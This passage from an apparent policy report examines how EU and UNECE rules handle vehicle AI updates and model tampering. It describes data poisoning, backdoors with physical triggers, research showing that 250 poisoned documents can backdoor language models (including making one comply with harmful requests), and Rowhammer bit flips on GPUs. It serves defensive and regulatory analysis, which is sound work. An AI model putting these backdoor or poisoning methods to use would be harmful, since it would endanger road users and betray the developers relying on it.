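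A patch to the traffic system's communications library should normally not count as a substantial modification. If every security improvement counted, providers would have a reason to delay repairs, as they may already have with exempt older systems. The wording does leave room for the opposite reading, since compliance with Article 15 could be "affected" by an improvement as well as by a decline.

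Whether a retrained model needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider planned. Suppose the original documentation for a traffic-light system provides for retraining every three months on new traffic counts, and requires each new model to give pedestrians at least ten seconds of green and pass 2,000 fixed test scenarios. A new model within those limits should not need a new assessment. If it also starts to control tram crossings, its purpose has changed and it probably needs one.

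Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes planned in advance only for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. As in Article 15(4), it is unclear whether this includes systems retrained by hand. The uncertainty matters less here, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for every kind of system.

Article 43(4) refers to predetermined changes to both the system and its performance, so a provider's plan should set limits that someone can check. A general statement such as "we may retrain the model when necessary" shouldn't be enough.

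A new assessment would also be less of an obstacle for a traffic system than a new approval would be for a vehicle, because the provider carries out the assessment alone. This makes the assessment quicker but less independent.

### Patching fast or testing again

Attackers can find the flaw a patch repairs by comparing the old and new software, then write an attack for cars that haven't installed the update. The security firm Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 32 days to exploit a flaw in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Those figures cover software in general and predate today's AI agents, which can do much of the comparison. A carmaker therefore takes a considerable risk if it plans on having even five days to update its cars.

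A hasty update can also do harm without an attacker. In November 2023, the carmaker Rivian sent a software build with the wrong security certificates, which disabled the screens in some of its cars. In October 2025, an update caused some Jeep Wrangler hybrids to lose power while people were driving them.

Recalls show that software repairs can reach a fleet quickly but need testing. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to its Autopilot driver assistance, mostly through an over-the-air update. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes of cars that had received it. Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis in 2024 after one hit a telephone pole, and technicians installed the new software at its depots. A robotaxi company can do this because its cars return regularly, but a carmaker can't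 do the same for 2 million private customers.

Keeping security patches separate from new functions can reduce the conflict, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires this where feasible for the products it covers. The robotaxi company could then send the library patch immediately and test the new cyclist model for longer. Separating them doesn't help when the security flaw is in the model itself, because the repair may change how the car drives.

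The company can also release an update in stages. Suppose a fault affects one car in 100. If the company starts with 50 cars, it has about a 40% chance of seeing the fault. With 500 cars, the chance is over 99%. But attackers can study the patch as soon as the first cars receive it, while thousands of others are still vulnerable, so a slow release suits new functions better than urgent security patches.

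A temporary restriction can allow time for tests. The company could switch off remote guidance until it has repaired the library. This would inconvenience passengers whose cars get stuck, but it would close the attacker's route without introducing new driving behaviour, much as the mobile operator's block did for the Jeep.

The approval procedure could also be faster. R156 sets no deadline for the authority's decision on a modification. The 2026 proposals would let manufacturers avoid repeating tests when they seek separate approvals for new and registered vehicles, which would save time without removing the check. Vehicle regulators could go further and borrow the AI Act's idea of planned changes. An authority could approve limits for a retrained model in advance, such as a maximum rate of false braking and a fixed set of attack tests, and let the manufacturer release any version that stays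 within them. The authority would need to keep some test scenarios secret, or the manufacturer could train the model to pass them.

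## How can an AI model be tampered with, and what protects it?

Model tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's weights, code or configuration. An attacker can get a similar result by poisoning the training data, without touching the model. Signed updates protect a model while it is being sent to a car, but someone could still alter it before the company signs it or after the car loads it.

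### Five places to alter a model

Suppose a robotaxi company needs a model that detects cyclists. It downloads a public collection of street pictures, buys a pre-trained vision model from a supplier, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of its own pictures. It stores the finished model on a server and sends it to 5,000 cars, which each load the weights into memory to run it.

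An attacker could interfere at any of these points. A contributor to the public collection can add pictures with false labels. An employee of the supplier, or an intruder on its servers, can corrupt the pre-trained model. If the company hires contractors to label its own pictures, one of them could mislabel some on purpose. An intruder on the company's server can swap the finished model file for another. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file, so a tampered file may also attack that computer. Malicious software in the car may be able to change the weights in memory without changing the stored file.

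Attacks on the early stages need the least access. Someone who poisons a public collection of pictures doesn't have to break into the company, but can't be sure that the company will use them or that the model will learn from them. An intruder who replaces the finished model file has much more control, but has to get past the company's security.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Clumsy tampering makes a model worse at everything, so any accuracy test will reveal it. A careful attacker instead plants a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, and then does what the attacker chose. For example, the attacker could add pictures to the training data of cyclists carrying a certain checked bag, labelled as containing no cyclist. The trained model detects every cyclist except those with the bag.

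Suppose the bag appears in one street picture in a million, and the company tests the model on 100,000 random pictures. The probability that at least one of them shows the bag is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. To raise it to 95%, the company would need about 3 million pictures. If the attacker designed a pattern that exists nowhere else, no number of ordinary pictures would be enough.

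Even if one test picture showed the bag, the company would probably not realise that the model had been tampered with. A model that is right 98% of the time makes about 2,000 mistakes in 100,000 pictures, and the missed cyclist would look like just another one. To find the tampering, an engineer would have to suspect the bag and test it separately.

Some triggers work only in combination with something else. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studies models that label each part of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. One of its backdoors responds to a printed pattern only when it is on a particular object, such as the back of a red car. A tester who found the pattern and tried it on a blue car would see nothing unusual.

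### How many poisoned examples are enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make poisoning impractical as training sets grow.

Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times,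 for 72 models in all.

Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

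In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning a bought model on clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor, but a company can't rely on it to remove one.

These results don't show that 250 pictures could poison a driving model. Writing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a simple behaviour, whereas a driving model's camera would see the trigger from many angles and in changing light. Still, a carmaker that doubles its training set can't assume the extra data has halved the risk.

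### Backdoors in driving models

In *MOBA* (2025), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues planted a backdoor in models that detect objects with lidar. Their imagined attacker alters a small part of a public dataset and has no access to the carmaker's training process or model. The attacker later puts a patch of reflective coating on their own car. Other cars that run the poisoned model then fail to detect that car or underestimate its size.

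Earlier backdoors of this kind often failed outside simulation, because real materials reflect laser light differently from simulated ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues modelled how the coating reflects light at different angles and distances, so that the simulated patch in the training data would match the real one. The attack succeeded 93.5% of the time in tests with data recorded outdoors. It also worked on models that combine lidar with a camera.

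Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, attacked four lane-detection models in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025). Their backdoors made the models shift the lanes sideways, rotate them or miss them. They used an image generator to make triggers that blend into the road scene, and their attack succeeded more often than earlier ones. They point out that such backdoors are hard to detect because results on clean validation data don't change.

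The attacker Liao and colleagues describe needs much more access, however, including the original training data and knowledge of which model the victim will use. A dishonest supplier or employee is more likely to have that access than a stranger. The paper also gives 10% as an example of a "small portion" of poisoned data. In a collection of a million pictures, that would be 100,000, which a carmaker would be more likely to notice than 250.

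A backdoor in one part of the driving software can also affect the next part. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a "world model", which predicts what the road ahead will look like so that another program can plan the car's path. The trigger is a particular rider. When the rider appears, the poisoned world model predicts a clear road, so the planned path goes straight on instead of moving left to avoid the rider, as it does with a clean model. Testing the planning program by itself would not reveal the problem, because that program responds sensibly to a false prediction.

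These experiments are good evidence that driving models can learn backdoors with physical triggers. Because they start with poisoned data, they are little help in judging how hard it would be to get such data into a carmaker's own collection. If an attacker succeeded, every car that received the model would have the backdoor, and the attacker could use it without a laser or transmitter at the roadside.

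### Changing the weights in memory

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits. The attacker never writes to the victim's data, so ordinary access controls don't stop the change.

One flipped bit can ruin a model because of how computers store its weights. A common 16-bit format splits each number into a sign, an exponent, which sets the scale, and a fraction, which sets the exact value. If the highest bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as large. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

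In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000 and used four of them against five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and each reduced the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. These accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough to ruin a model with one of the damaging flips.

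The attack worked only if the attacker shared the GPU with the victim, as can happen in cloud computing, and error correction was off. The same method flipped no bits on two other NVIDIA GPUs. Switching error correction on would have stopped the attack, but it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI tasks by 3% to 10%.

A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction was no longer enough. It can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but when three are wrong it may change the block to another wrong value. They found 387 double flips and two triple flips on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs in tests that mostly ran without error correction. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and, in another attack, gained full control of the computer.

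According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, three flipped bits could leave a wrong weight in a model without anyone noticing, and the researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with memory isolation and monitoring for memory errors, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers.

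The direct threat to cars seems small for now. Strangers can't normally rent time on a car's driving computer, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it. Many car computers also use a different type of memory from these GPUs, although researchers have previously flipped bits in that type too. The risk would be greater in a car that ran downloaded entertainment apps on the same chip as the driving software.

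The results matter more for a carmaker's training servers if other cloud customers share those servers. A random bit flip that destroyed a model's accuracy would show up in the next test. An attacker who used Rowhammer to take over the server could do more harm by planting a backdoor before the company signed the model.

### Defences and their limits

Data provenance means recording where each training example came from, who labelled it and who changed it. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the company can remove everything that person labelled and retrain the model. But the records don't show that a contributor was honest, and spot checks rarely find a few bad examples in a huge collection. Souly and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents into the training text of their largest models, which was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length. A reviewer who read 10,000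 of those at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries used to build a model, with their versions. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, the company can use the list to quickly find which of its cars are affected. The list doesn't help with poisoning that nobody has discovered, and it is only as complete as the information suppliers provide.

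A signature on a model file proves that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it, but not that the model was sound at the time. If the model already had a backdoor, the car will still accept the signature and install the model. The company should therefore sign a model only after testing it, and keep test results that refer to that exact file.

If the car's secure start-up also covers the model file, it can detect a replaced file, but not a bit that flips an hour later. The car could repeat the check while driving, but each check takes time. If checking the whole model takes one second and the car does it once a minute, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second could still send up to 1,800 pictures to a damaged model between checks.

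Backdoor detection means checking a model or its training data for signs of a trigger. One method searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different pictures. It works best for simple triggers, such as a coloured square, and less well for triggers that resemble ordinary scenery or work only on certain pictures, such as those of red cars. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing inputs and outputs will find. A scan that finds nothing is therefore evidence only against the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

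Runtime monitoring checks the model's output while the car is driving, for example by comparing it with radar data. This can work even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned or how it happened, so it is especially useful for a bought model. But the source used for comparison has to be independent, because two models trained on the same poisoned dataset may make the same mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues' attack also worked on models that combined two sensors.

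### How the rules cover each stage

Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists data poisoning and model poisoning. Annex 5 of R155 applies to the robotaxi instead. It lists manipulated software, parameters and supplied parts, but doesn't mention training.

| Stage | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Closest entry in R155, Annex 5 | Mitigation listed in R155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | 12.3, software manipulated before an update, on a broad reading | Secure update procedures |
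| Pre-trained component | Model poisoning | 27.1, hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" | Best practices for development |
| Fine-tuning | Data poisoning | 12.3, on a broad reading | Secure update procedures |
| Stored model | General duty to resist attacks | 12.3 before an update; 23.1, fabricated software, in the car | Secure update procedures; access control |
| Running model | General duty to resist attacks | 25.1, falsified parameters, on a broad reading | Access control |

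The AI Act covers fine-tuning most clearly if fine-tuning data counts as training data, as it does in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard. Article 15(5) doesn't name changes to stored or running weights, but an intruder who makes them is exploiting a vulnerability to alter the system's outputs, which the article's general duty covers.

Entry 12.3 in UNECE's R155 describes software that is corrupt even though the update process is intact. A model trained on poisoned data fits this description in its effect, but the attacker manipulated pictures and labels, not software. Even if the entry covers such a model, the mitigation it lists, a secure update process, wouldn't help because it would still deliver the poisoned model.

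Entry 25.1 covers falsified "configuration parameters" of key functions, such as brake data and the threshold for releasing an airbag. Engineers also call a model's weights parameters, but nobody configures weights as settings, so the entry fits them only loosely. For a changed file in the car, it matters little whether entry 23.1 or 25.1 applies, because both list access control. Access control makes Rowhammer harder by keeping the attacker's program off the computer, but it does not prevent the bit flips once the program is running.

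R155 fills these gaps by requiring carmakers to consider every other relevant risk, so an authority could ask how a carmaker protects its training data. But R155 gives the authority less guidance on what to ask than Article 15(5) would.

### A poisoned model from a supplier

Suppose an engineer at the supplier planted the backdoor that makes the model miss cyclists carrying a checkered bag. The robotaxi company bought the model in good faith and built it into a vehicle type.

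Entry 27.1 fits this case well because it covers software engineered to enable an attack, regardless of who engineered it or whether the supplier's managers knew. The company must also identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type. Before approval, the authority checks that the company has taken the measures needed to "collect and verify" the required information through the supply chain. A supplier's written assurance that the model is clean provides information but does little to verify it.

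The supplier might refuse to describe its training data because it is a trade secret. R155 requires the authority to treat such information as confidential, but the manufacturer or supplier must still provide enough of it for proper checks. The authority must refuse approval if it doesn't have enough information to assess the vehicle's security. The company can then persuade the supplier, find other evidence that satisfies the authority, or use another model.

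R155 doesn't specify what evidence a carmaker must get about a model. A sensible contract would require a component list, records of where the training data came from, the supplier's test results and prompt warning of any attack. It would also give the carmaker enough access to run its own backdoor tests. The AI Act wouldn't regulate this supplier's model directly. Nolte and colleagues explain that the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, but not models built for a single task. If the same supplier sold a model for a city's traffic-light controller, the controller's provider would be responsible for meeting Article 15, with the help of a written supplier agreement.

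If the company discovers the backdoor after the cars are on the road, the "reasonable timeframe" that R155 allows for a response should be very short. The company should restrict or suspend driverless operation immediately unless another sensor reliably detects cyclists. It should also keep a copy of the poisoned model and the relevant logs for investigators, and check which of its other vehicles use the same model.

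Going back to the previous version won't help if it was built on the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning on clean pictures might only weaken the backdoor. The safest repair is to start again from a different pre-trained model, which means new driving tests and probably an extension of the approval. The company would also struggle to justify waiting until its annual report to tell the authority about this attack. EU type-approval law separately requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk.

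R155 requires proportionate protection and sufficient testing, not perfect results, so the backdoor alone doesn't prove that the company broke the rules. The company would have a good defence if it had checked the supplier's data records, searched for backdoors and used an independent sensor to detect cyclists. Relying on the supplier's signature and a high accuracy score would not be a good defence, because neither could have revealed the backdoor.
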